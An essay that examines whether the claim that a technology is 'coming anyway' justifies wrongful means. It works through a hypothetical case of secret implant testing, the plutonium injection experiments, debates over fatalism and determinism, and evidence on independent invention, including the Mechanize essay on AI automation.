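# Whether the inevitability of a technology justifies the means used to pursue it

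## The argument and its premises

People who build or promote a technology often answer moral objections by saying that it is coming anyway. Politicians have said this about arms exports and company founders about artificial intelligence, and revolutionary Marxists made a similar but much grander claim about socialism. All of them start from an inevitability premise, the claim that a technology or social outcome will come about whatever the person under judgment does. Some infer only that protest is a waste of time, while others draw the bolder conclusion that they may pursue the outcome by means that would ordinarily be wrong. Means here are the acts by which people pursue an outcome, including what they do to others along the way.

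In a hypothetical case, a laboratory is developing a small implant that blocks chronic pain, and a rival abroad is about a year from developing the same thing. To save time, the laboratory's director arranges for surgeons at a partner hospital to put the implant into forty patients who are already under anaesthetic for other operations. Nobody tells the patients. When one of the surgeons objects, the director answers that these implants will soon be everywhere, whatever the two of them do.

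As an answer to the surgeon this leaves most of the argument unspoken. Filled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Pain-blocking implants will come into use whatever this laboratory does.
2. If an outcome will come about whatever someone does, it is not wrong for that person to help bring it about.
3. So it is not wrong for the laboratory to help bring the implants into use (from 1 and 2).
4. Testing the implant on the forty patients serves that outcome.
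5. If it is not wrong for someone to help bring about an outcome, it is not wrong for them to use means that serve it.
6. So it is not wrong for the laboratory to test the implant on the forty patients (from 3, 4 and 5).

The director has said only line 1 aloud. It is a forecast of the kind a market analyst might make. Lines 2 and 5 are moral claims, which no forecast could establish. The patients first appear in line 4.

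### Wrong, justified, excused

"Not wrong" here means only permissible. The director need not claim that the secret tests are admirable or that the surgeon has a duty to carry them out.

He does have to offer a justification, though, not an excuse. J. L. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, distinguished the two by what the accused person concedes. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility, or any. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification and "there was a wasp" is an excuse. If the director pleaded that his investors were about to close the laboratory and he had not slept for a week, he would be asking for less blame, and the patients would have the same complaint. "It was coming anyway"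 can easily be taken as either. A listener who feels that it lessens the blame may believe that he has granted line 6, when he has granted only an excuse.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, adds a condition about motive. He holds that a person is justified in an act only if they had reasons for it that conflicting reasons did not defeat, and acted on those reasons. A director who ran the tests to win a prize, and thought of inevitability only when the surgeon complained, would fail that condition even if his forecast was correct.

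Something close to the invented case happened in the 1940s, when American researchers injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients without their informed consent. They wanted to track the metal through the body so that they could estimate atomic weapons workers' exposure from what they excreted. Michael Yesley, a lawyer at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, reviewed the affair in Los Alamos Science's *“Ethical Harm” and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* (1995), after a federal committee had investigated it. The committee found no evidence that the injections had injured anyone, and it agreed that the results still benefited nuclear workers. But it judged the experiment unethical because the researchers had deceived the patients and used them as means to other people's ends.

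The committee judged the people involved less harshly. Doctors of the period often used patients as research subjects without telling them, and the committee accepted that "culturally induced moral ignorance" can excuse someone who has done wrong. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* held officials and investigators blameworthy for having no policies to protect subjects who could not benefit medically from the research.

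How much it matters that nobody was injured depends on one's moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their results compared with the alternatives. A consequentialist would weigh relieving people's chronic pain a year earlier against the surgical risk to the forty patients and the loss of trust if the story came out. She would then compare the secret tests with the laboratory's other options, including asking the patients first, and could conclude that the director acted wrongly. Yesley thought that most of the eighteen plutonium patients, or others in their place, would probably have agreed if asked.

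A moral constraint is a rule against treating people in certain ways that holds even when breaking it would have better results. Someone who accepts a constraint against operating on people without their consent will say the director wronged the forty patients even if all of them went home healthy. The committee likewise held that the plutonium patients "were wronged even if they were not harmed". The usual justification for such a rule comes from the Belmont Report, a founding American statement of research ethics. Loyola Marymount University's *Basic Ethical Principles* summarises the report as deriving the requirement of informed, voluntary consent from respect for persons as autonomous agents. A constraint need not be absolute. The committee allowed that "extraordinary circumstances" might justify deceiving people and using them as mere means, but did not think the national security interests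 behind the plutonium research met that standard.

The inevitability premise changes a consequentialist's calculation. If the implants will arrive in any case, their benefits and harms appear on both sides of the comparison, so only the differences count, such as an earlier date or forty patients who were not asked for consent. It is much less clear what the premise is supposed to change for someone who accepts the constraint.

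### Four conclusions from one premise

People draw at least four conclusions from "it is coming anyway", often without noticing when they switch between them. Each conclusion needs another premise, and these added premises have little in common.

The mildest conclusion drawn from inevitability is that objecting is pointless. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center describes a common message about AI, which the ethicist thinks is misleading, that the time for scepticism has passed and anyone who stands in the way is as hopeless as the hand weavers who resisted the mechanical loom. *Rethinking Technology, Revitalising Ethics* takes the thought further under the name "technological fatalism". If society has lost control of technology, discussing ethics at all looks moot. Reaching either conclusion from the forecast requires a stopping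 premise, that the only point of a moral objection is to stop the outcome. But the surgeon may object because she wants the hospital to ask the patients, wants a record of what it did to them, or simply refuses to hold the scalpel.

A second conclusion, line 3 of the argument, is that taking part is permissible. Line 2 relies on a no-difference premise, that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, appealed to something like this premise in July 2002, when he said that if Britain closed its defence industry, someone else would supply the arms. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes the remark and replies that even consequentialists cannot argue this way, since they hold that an act with bad consequences is wrong whatever others would have done. This reply is hasty, because consequentialists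 normally compare an act with its alternatives, as Blair did.

The essay is stronger on responsibility. It describes a group of young men who come across an old person alone. One of them is determined that somebody in the group should rob the person, and nobody can dissuade him. If one of the others commits the robbery, few people would call him blameless just because it was going to happen anyway. Anyone who blames him has to reject the no-difference premise or explain why his case is special.

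The director has to show that he may take part even by means that would otherwise be wrong. For this he relies on line 5, the premise that permission to pursue an end carries over to the means that serve it (the carry-over premise). Hardly anyone accepts this without limits. A traveller who is allowed to catch a train is not allowed to knock people off the platform to do it. A defender therefore has to narrow the premise, most naturally to means that are necessary for the outcome.

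The boldest conclusion is that people have a duty to hasten the outcome. Inevitability alone doesn't support this, since many inevitable things are bad. Every patient in the hospital will die some day, but no doctor infers a duty to make that happen sooner. The argument also needs the premise that the outcome is good, and that having it sooner is better by enough to oblige people to speed it up. This conclusion is also in some tension with the claim that taking part is permissible. The director who says that his work makes no difference cannot also say that patients in pain are waiting on it, unless he means that the implants will inevitably arrive but that their date can still change.

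### Three forms of the argument

The premises combine in three main ways. The first is the argument from history, which holds that the outcome is historically necessary, so whatever serves it is permitted or required. It is best known from the Marxist debate over whether the coming of socialism could justify violence committed for its sake. A director using this argument would say that medicine moves by its own laws towards the conquest of pain, and that the forty patients lie on its path. Because the argument directly concerns means and duty, it relies on the carry-over premise and the value premise. It does not require a particular rival.

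The replaceability argument, which is more modest and far more common, is that if I do not do something, someone else will, so my doing it makes no moral difference. Blair's remark about arms has this form. The argument depends on the no-difference premise and on there being a real substitute who would do much the same thing at much the same time.

The race argument relies on a threat instead. The technology will exist, so it is better that we build it first than that someone worse does. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk, some months before they helped found OpenAI. Altman thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The laboratory's director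 could make the same argument if his rival meant to sell the implant only to armies, to keep wounded soldiers fighting.

People often combine the replaceability and race arguments, although their premises conflict. The replaceability argument requires that it matter little who builds the technology, while the race argument requires that it matter a great deal. A director who tells the surgeon both that the rival would do exactly the same and that the rival must not get there first should choose between the two claims.

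### The remark as a reason for doubt

Some people say "it will happen anyway" as bystanders commenting on the value of the moral debate itself, rather than to defend a laboratory. *‘But it will happen anyway’* (2009), a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses this use of the remark. The writer admits to having been drawn to it, finds it puzzling on reflection, and considers several possible meanings.

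The inevitability claim could be empirical, that science and technology advance whether or not moralists approve. The post rejects this as a general truth. Many people denounced eugenics and the experiments of Nazi doctors, and nobody thinks that such experiments must take place merely because someone can conceive of them. The post also cites abortion, which opponents were still contesting. The writer thought they might yet overturn some of the American law that had made it widely available, and in 2022 the US Supreme Court did end the constitutional right to abortion. A more limited generalization survives, that an advance will probably be developed, spread and win acceptance if it attracts enough people and does not provoke deep and lasting repugnance in large parts of the population. This supports a forecast about some technologies, but it cannot show that objecting is pointless, because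 one of its conditions is the absence of lasting repugnance, and whether repugnance lasts depends partly on whether people go on voicing it. As the post points out, a forecast of acceptance also does not make the practice right, since people may come to accept something because their moral sense has decayed.

The remark is more useful as advice about moral effort. A campaign against the technology may be futile, and the same energy might go into reducing the harm it does. According to the post, this pragmatism is sensible where the wrong is moderate, but where the wrong is deep it may itself be morally compromising, even if some tragic situations call for it. The advice is meant for critics and doesn't justify anything the director does. A surgeon who followed it might well stop arguing about whether pain implants should exist and put all her effort into the missing consent forms.

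The writer's preferred interpretation is based on past moral error. People once found a great many practices repugnant that almost nobody minds now. If they were mistaken, we may be mistaken too, and a forecast that a technology will win acceptance becomes a forecast that people will correctly recognise it was innocent all along. Anyone who rejects this must be willing to condemn many practices that are now ordinary, which most people would find absurd. The writer claims only that past mistakes, though they do not prove a present one, may lower a critic's confidence enough to make the pragmatic course reasonable. The writer also argues that a person who responded to television or the internet only by listing moral pros and cons would have missed what was happening, and that excessive moralising can be a vice.

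The appeal to past error is a good argument against being certain that pain implants are an abomination. But past errors include mistaken approval as well as mistaken disgust. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that physicians in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients as research subjects without their awareness or consent, a practice that a later generation condemned. Cases like that one should reduce the director's confidence at least as much as the surgeon's.

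## What "inevitable" must mean for the argument to work

The laboratory director told the surgeon that pain-blocking implants would soon be everywhere, whatever the two of them did. An astronomer could say the same about the next solar eclipse. A traffic reporter can predict a jam on the roads out of a large city before a public holiday with nearly as much confidence, but the jam will form only because thousands of people decide to drive.

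People call both the eclipse and the jam inevitable. A technology is like the jam, because it comes into use only if somebody builds it and other people adopt it. The director talks as if the implants, like the eclipse, would arrive whatever anyone did.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew an argument that every outcome is like an eclipse, in that nothing people do affects it. The earliest full version to survive is in Cicero's *De Fato* (translated 1942), a dialogue the Roman statesman wrote after Julius Caesar's murder. Someone tells a sick man that if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he will not, whether or not he calls one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

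Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who followed it would never do anything. Cicero points out that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by starting from the premise that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. A modern forecaster who would never mention fate can therefore make the same mistake.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, had a particular need to answer the idle argument because he believed in fate. He defined it as an eternal and unalterable series of circumstances, Gellius reports in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), yet he held that people control their own plans and decisions. His answer distinguished simple facts from complex ones. "Socrates will die on such a day" was his example of a simple fact, since the date is settled whatever Socrates does. "Milo will wrestle at Olympia" is complex.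 It would be silly to infer that Milo will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because he can't wrestle without one. Similarly, if Laius is going to have a son, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Chrysippus called such events "condestinate", meaning that fate has settled them together. If the sick man is going to recover because a doctor treats him, then he is also fated to call the doctor.

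The mistake in the idle argument is to infer "you will recover whether or not you call a doctor" from "you will recover". A forecast that something will happen leaves open what it depends on, so adding "whatever you do" makes a second claim that needs its own evidence. The director's first premise was that implants will come into use whatever his laboratory does. Evidence that implants are coming supports the forecast, but not the claim that it holds regardless of what the laboratory does.

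Chrysippus's example of a simple fact is not very good. Socrates died when he did because an Athenian jury condemned him and he refused to escape from prison. If even the date of a man's death can depend on what he and others decide, it is hard to think of any simple facts about inventions.

### Because of what people will do

Marxists have their own version of the sick man's problem. If the socialist revolution is inevitable, why should anyone organise it? The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered this in a footnote to *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, which Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* quotes. In so far as the revolution is inevitable, Cohen wrote, it is so "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", and not in spite of what they may do. The revolution and the revolutionaries' efforts therefore occur together or not at all, as in Chrysippus's reply,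 but with rational self-interest in the place of fate.

However, "bound to" is probably too strong. The Jacobin article concedes that not everyone is equally rational, and it compares Marxist predictions to the supply and demand curves in economics textbooks, which also assume that people will mostly pursue their interests. Such forecasts of people's choices can be good, but some people choose unexpectedly.

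Cohen also told a story, which he called "somewhat naive", about a poor community of equals who want more water on their fields. One of them proposes treadmills on the river bank, and everyone agrees. Nobody volunteers to tread, so they pick the treaders by lot. The work is so unpleasant that the treaders won't do it properly without supervision, and plenty of people apply to be supervisors. The community ends up with classes. Cohen used the story to explain how the needs of production can change social relations, but it also illustrates an outcome that an observer might have foreseen even though it consists entirely of decisions. Suppose a supervisor beats the treaders. He can't defend himself by saying that a harsh class system was coming anyway, because his beatings are part of what makes it harsh.

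The point is clearer with a single culprit. An accountant intends to steal from his firm's pension fund, and a friend who knows him well predicts with near certainty that the money will disappear. The accountant cannot cite the prediction in his defence, since it is reliable only because he intends to steal. When an outcome is certain because of what a person is going to do, that person cannot use the certainty to show that his action is harmless or beyond his control.

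An outcome can be inevitable relative to one person, because it will come whatever she does, and still depend completely on the people around her. Each driver in the holiday jam can truthfully say that there would have been a jam without her. The director might claim no more than this. His rival abroad would finish the implant if he stopped, the rival's director could say the same about him, and both could be right. But if the surgeon got the two directors into one room, they could not tell her that implants were coming whatever they did, since they would be the reason that implants were coming. Each can claim only that someone else would do the work if he stopped. That is a claim about substitutes rather than about history or technology in general, and it may or may not lighten his responsibility.

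### Berlin's charge and Deutscher's reply

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that people who talk of inevitability are often looking for an excuse. He argued this in a lecture at the London School of Economics in May 1953, which Isaiah Berlin Online records under the title "History as an Alibi", and published it the following year as *Historical Inevitability*. Larsen, in *John Plamenatz on ‘Historical Inevitability’*, quotes Berlin calling determinism "one of the great alibis" of people who do not want to face their responsibility. Such people can think of themselves as soldiers in a marching army whose goals somebody else has chosen.

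*A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin's Philosophy of History* (Maar, 2020) reconstructs an argument from the lecture. To blame someone is to assume that he could have acted differently. According to historical determinism, laws and earlier conditions settle every event, including every decision, so nobody could ever have acted differently. Denouncing Attila or Hitler would then make as much sense as "addressing sermons to a tree". But people judge one another, and historians judge the people they write about, and Berlin thought we could not give up these judgments without remaking our whole moral language. He took this as reason enough to reject determinist explanations of history.

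Critics of the Stoics had argued in much the same way. They said that if everything happens by fate, the causes of our desires lie outside us, so neither our desires nor our actions are in our power, and praise and punishment are unjust. They found that conclusion unacceptable and inferred that not everything happens by fate. Cicero also reports a shorter version by Carneades, who thought the idle argument careless. Carneades argued that if fate ruled everything, nothing would be in our power, but something is. Neither these critics nor Berlin showed on independent grounds that determinism is false. At most, they showed what believing it would require us to give up, and a stubborn determinist could accept that.

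Isaac Deutscher, a Marxist historian and biographer of Trotsky, denied that there was such a drawback. In *Determinists All*, a review of Berlin for the Observer, Deutscher (1955) agreed that Berlin was right to denounce people who use inevitability as a "moral alibi", and that the old German Social Democrats had often excused their own quietism and futility in that way. But he objected that Berlin had failed to distinguish determinism from fatalism. His short review didn't define either term, but the usual distinction is that a determinist thinks choices have causes and outcomes depend on choices, as with the traffic jam, while a fatalist thinks the outcome will come whatever anyone chooses, as with the eclipse. A determinist can therefore say that the sick man recovered because he called the doctor, whereas a fatalist would have to say that he would have recovered anyway.

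Deutscher's evidence was that Communists, the chief determinists of the day, were far from passive, and that Marx himself had wanted philosophers to change the world. Larsen describes a letter to Berlin in which the political theorist John Plamenatz made a related point. Plamenatz wrote that determinism attracts "the brave and self-reliant" as much as it attracts people who want to hide. His example was the Calvinists, whose belief in predestination, he argued, had made them better friends of freedom than the Catholic Church.

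This is good evidence against the idea that determinists are passive. It is weaker evidence against the charge that they use determinism as an alibi, because a person can be extremely energetic, like Berlin's marching soldier, and still feel that none of what he does is his fault.

A better reply to Berlin comes from compatibilism, the view that a choice can have causes and still be the chooser's own, so that we can fairly blame the chooser for it. Chrysippus defended an early form of this view with the example of a roller. Someone who pushes a roller starts it moving, but its capacity to roll comes from its shape. Likewise, something we see or hear prompts us from outside, but whether we assent to it depends on what our minds are like. Chrysippus called the push an "auxiliary and proximate" cause, as opposed to a "perfect and principal" one. News of the rival's progress pushes the director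 in this sense. A different director might have heard the same news and asked the forty patients for their consent, and we can fairly judge the two directors on that difference.

Someone on Berlin's side will answer that the director no more chose his character than the roller chose its shape. Philosophers still disagree about this. Maar calls Berlin's premise that determinism leaves no room for free agency "rather controversial". Cicero suspected that Chrysippus and his opponents differed only in words.

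We can judge the director without settling the free will debate. If the compatibilists are right, he can be blamed for his decision even though it had causes. If determinism is true and Berlin is right about what would follow, blame makes no sense for anyone, including the surgeon if she refused to operate and a saboteur who burned the laboratory down. A defence that covers all of them equally doesn't support the secret tests in particular. The tests would be permissible only in the sense that everything anyone does would be.

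### Some date, some form, someone

Most people who call a technology inevitable have no theory of determinism in mind. They are making a forecast, and usually a vague one. "Pain-blocking implants are inevitable" could mean any of the following:

- **At some date:** implants will come into use sooner or later.
- **In some form:** some device of this general kind will come into use, though perhaps not this one.
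- **By someone:** some laboratory or other will develop it.
- **By us, now, in this way:** this laboratory will develop this implant this year, by testing it on forty people who have not agreed.

These are easy to confuse, because a speaker can gather evidence for a vague version and then draw a conclusion from a specific one. For example, knowing that somebody will win the lottery doesn't justify a particular ticket holder in spending money as if they will win.

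The date matters a great deal to a patient in constant pain, who could get relief in two years or in thirty, and to a hospital that has to write rules for the device. A forecast without a date also carries little risk for the forecaster, who can always ask doubters to wait longer.

People who are sure that something is coming may pay too little attention to what form it takes. According to a Jacobin article, Cohen criticised Marx and Engels for this in a later book. The two tended to picture a single new society "gestating in the womb" of the old one, rather than several possible successors, so many of their followers neglected the hard job of working out what a socialist society should be like. The article adds that this neglect arguably had terrible consequences in the twentieth century. With the implants, the form might include whether a patient can switch the device off herself or has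 to ask an employer or an army doctor, and the implants' inevitability would be no reason to leave that to chance.

If it is certain only that someone will develop the implant, the director may not be the one who does, and the method is still undecided. For example, the rival laboratory may be asking its patients for consent.

The broader forecasts could be true whatever the director does, but they don't cover the secret tests on the forty patients. Only the most specific forecast does, and he cannot claim that it is inevitable in the same sense, because it depends on him. "We will run these tests whatever we do" is a contradiction, since running the tests is one of the things he might or might not do. If he says only "we will run these tests", he is announcing a decision, because he is in charge, and the surgeon is entitled to ask for his reasons. Other people can predict what he will do,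 as the friend predicted the accountant's theft, but he cannot treat his own decision as a fact about the future that he has discovered.

### Preventing and abstaining

The director might try another route, by way of the principle that "ought implies can". It holds that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A lifeguard has no duty to save two swimmers at once if she can reach only one of them. Applied to the implants, the argument goes like this:

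1. If the director has a duty to prevent implants from coming into use, he is able to prevent it.
2. He is not able to prevent it.
3. So he has no duty to prevent it.

This is valid, and if his forecast is right it may well be sound. But the surgeon objected to his testing pain implants on people who had not agreed, not to his failure to rid the world of them. To answer her with the same principle, he would have to show that he is unable to abstain from the tests. The three lines contain no evidence of that, and being unable to prevent the implants doesn't establish it, just as a man who can't stop a riot can still choose not to loot.

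Sometimes a person really cannot abstain, for instance because someone has drugged him or is moving his arm by force. More often, people who say "I had no choice" mean that the alternative would have brought serious losses. If the director cancels the tests, he may lose his investors and the credit for getting there first. Those losses might help excuse him, and if they were terrible enough someone could try to justify the tests by them, but that argument would rest on the losses and would not need the claim of inevitability. He is also answerable for making himself unable to stop, for instance by signing contracts that leave him no way to withdraw.

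A person's action can be predictable even if he could have done otherwise. Chrysippus argued this against the logician Diodorus, who held that only what is or will be true is possible. Chrysippus replied that a jewel could break even if it never will, and that Cypselus did not have to become ruler of Corinth even though Apollo's oracle had announced his reign a thousand years earlier. Cicero doubted that a Stoic could say this consistently, since anyone who believes oracles are infallible seems committed to the view that what they foretell must happen. This difficulty does not arise for a market analyst who predicts that the director will go ahead with the tests, because she does not claim to be infallible. Even if she turns out to be right, she has not shown that he could not have cancelled them.

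The surgeon also has many options between preventing a technology and merely keeping out of it, and they depend on whether she acts alone. One surgeon probably cannot stop the tests, but all the surgeons at the hospital could stop them there in an afternoon by refusing to operate. Anyone who says that "we" can't prevent something should therefore say who "we" are. In his lecture Berlin quoted a remark by the American judge Louis Brandeis, which Deutscher thought very apt, that "the irresistible is often only that which is not resisted". Brandeis was right to say "often", because people sometimes resist and fail.

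### How to restate an inevitability claim

Most of these confusions go away if the speaker spells the forecast out. Anyone who hears that something is inevitable can ask for four details, or fill them in as charitably as possible:

1. **Agent.** Who is going to bring the outcome about, and whose actions is it supposed not to depend on?
2. **Date.** By when will it happen, so that after that date everyone could agree that the forecast was wrong?
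3. **Form.** What exactly will exist or happen, in enough detail to tell it apart from the nearest alternatives?
4. **Conditions.** What has to remain true in the meantime, and in particular, what do people have to go on choosing?

The last step is to look for the disputed act in the completed forecast. If the act is one of the forecast's conditions, the person who does it cannot defend it by saying the outcome was coming anyway. If it doesn't appear in the forecast, the forecast may be correct, but the act still needs a separate defence.

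Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability* (2024) quotes Marx and Engels in the *Communist Manifesto* on the bourgeoisie, the class that owns capital: "Its fall and the victory of the proletariat are equally inevitable." The agent is the proletariat, the class of wage workers, but Marx and Engels give no date. "Victory" could describe anything from an elected government that buys out the factory owners to an armed seizure of power by a single party. They state no conditions in this sentence, but in the one before it they describe the bourgeoisie as producing "its own gravediggers", so presumably capitalism has to go on creating a large working class. Cohen adds in a footnote that the workers have to act rationally.

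Restated, the sentence means roughly that if capitalism keeps producing a large class of wage workers, and if enough of them recognize their interests and act on them, they will take control of the economy in some form at some unknown date. A party official who has shot a prisoner for the sake of the revolution could believe all of this and still have to justify the shooting, because the workers might win without shooting anyone.

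## How to check the claim that a technology will be built anyway

Even a detailed prediction of who will build a technology, when, in what form and under what conditions can be wrong. Short of waiting, the best check is to look at how past technologies came about. People who believe in inevitability usually cite inventions that several people made independently, while doubters cite technologies that people could have had but did without.

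Many people who believe that a technology will be built anyway accept some version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society's choices shape it. Someone can accept only half of this view, for example by thinking that inventions arrive in a more or less fixed order but that each society decides what to do with them.

### Inventions with several inventors

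The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at roughly the same time. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly (2010), a technology writer who also believes in inevitability. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently invented the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor. They also thought that nobody could know an invention in advance, which makes their list hard to use for forecasting.

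Another sociologist, Merton (1961), took the idea further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. He called a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple" and one that only one person makes a "singleton". *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the singletons are the ones that need explaining. One explanation is that people stop looking for a discovery once somebody publishes it. Henry Cavendish was a useful exception, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and other scientists made them again.

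Two years later, Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science records thousands of multiples. He and Elinor Barber also found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in who had thought of something first, although Freud's biographer had described him as bored by the question. Scientists who believed that nobody else could make their discoveries would have little reason to hurry or to quarrel about who was first.

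How impressive these counts are depends on how broadly "the same invention" is defined. INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about this. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on Kelly's website, cites a history of Edison's lamp that names 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. That makes 24 inventions of one thing only if a lamp that burns out almost at once qualifies as "the light bulb". Merton was also generous about timing, counting rediscoveries made years later as well as discoveries made within weeks of each other.

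### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He compares this to pouring sand into a very large box. Where someone pours determines where the piles build up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills.

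Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could fail. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. The conjecture's condition would also fail if research effectively stopped before it was complete. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all.

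This is the most defensible version of the inevitability premise, but it is much weaker than people usually want it to be. It includes no date or builder, and it concerns basic capabilities rather than particular devices. The laboratory director in the earlier example could use it to argue that people will some day be able to block chronic pain, but a drug might do that just as well as an implant, and it might take two hundred years.

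### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, make a far bolder claim than Bostrom's. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever choices it makes now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain choosing a course, and they think people who put up barriers can only delay it.

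The founders start with inventions that different people made independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. For a recent example, the founders use the chip company Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

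The second part of their evidence is about whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. It nevertheless had irrigation, cities on a rectangular grid, dyed cotton cloth, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and they compare this to how vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved very similar eyes.

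The comparison of Spain and Mexico is better evidence that civilizations develop "roughly the same technologies" than that they do so "in roughly the same way". Ancient Mexicans put wheels on small figurines but, as far as archaeologists know, built no carts, presumably because a cart was not much use without horses or oxen. This fits the idea that circumstances shape technology, but it also means that two civilizations can have the same basic device and develop it very differently.

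The founders also answer two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job for nearly the same price. A fairer test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation. They think bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and America's 1990s attempt to control strong encryption, which collapsed within five years.

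They think AI is this kind of technology, since any country that refused it would fall far behind. They also think that AI that replaces workers will win out in the long run over AI that only assists them. For example, somebody has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, however good it is, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

They conclude that people should speed up full automation. The only real choice, they write, is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it. They argue separately that the benefits, including cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, will probably far outweigh the drawbacks, and they don't claim that their conclusion follows from inevitability alone. The essay's moral case therefore depends mostly on an ordinary claim about benefits and drawbacks. A reader who thinks full automation would be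 a disaster could accept the whole forecast and still try to delay it for as long as possible. The founders grant that delay may be possible.

Their rule about bans exempts technologies with good substitutes and technologies that pay off slowly. Both exemptions are reasonable, but together they make it easy to explain away any case where people did give up a technology, by deciding afterwards that its advantages can't have been overwhelming. To test the rule properly, someone would have to judge how large and how quick the advantages would be before knowing whether people gave the technology up.

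### How often somebody else has the idea

A list of ideas that several people had independently shows only that this can happen. Measuring how often it happens requires also counting the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to do this.

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Of those who answered, 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. This supports Merton less strongly than it seems to, because a career contains many projects. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was about half finished, the chance for a whole project was around 2.5%. A much later study of structural biology, a field with an unusually complete record of who was working on what,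 found that more than one team had made the discovery independently for 2.9% of proteins. The figure for American patents was lower still. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the 6.3 million or so successful applications from roughly the same period.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% each year, the idea would more likely than not stay unpublished for twenty years. The probability of that is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or roughly 54% to 67%.

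There is some evidence that such gaps occur. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

However, the calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that all ideas are alike, and Clancy doubts both assumptions. He concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest. Technologies that people call inevitable are usually ones that many already think will be big. These numbers are therefore a good reason to reject the claim that all inventions are inevitable, but they are weak evidence against the claim that AI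 is inevitable, or that the director's pain implants are.

Merton himself thought that discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know which scientists succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many competent people have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if a funding agency cut the number of grants on a problem to one or two, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was worried about agencies that wanted to avoid waste, but a government could use the same point to delay something dangerous.

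### Technologies that people gave up

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, briefly describes cases in which people delayed or abandoned a promising technology. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas says many people at the time thought some of these technologies were inevitable. Three of his cases show that restraint can have very different results.

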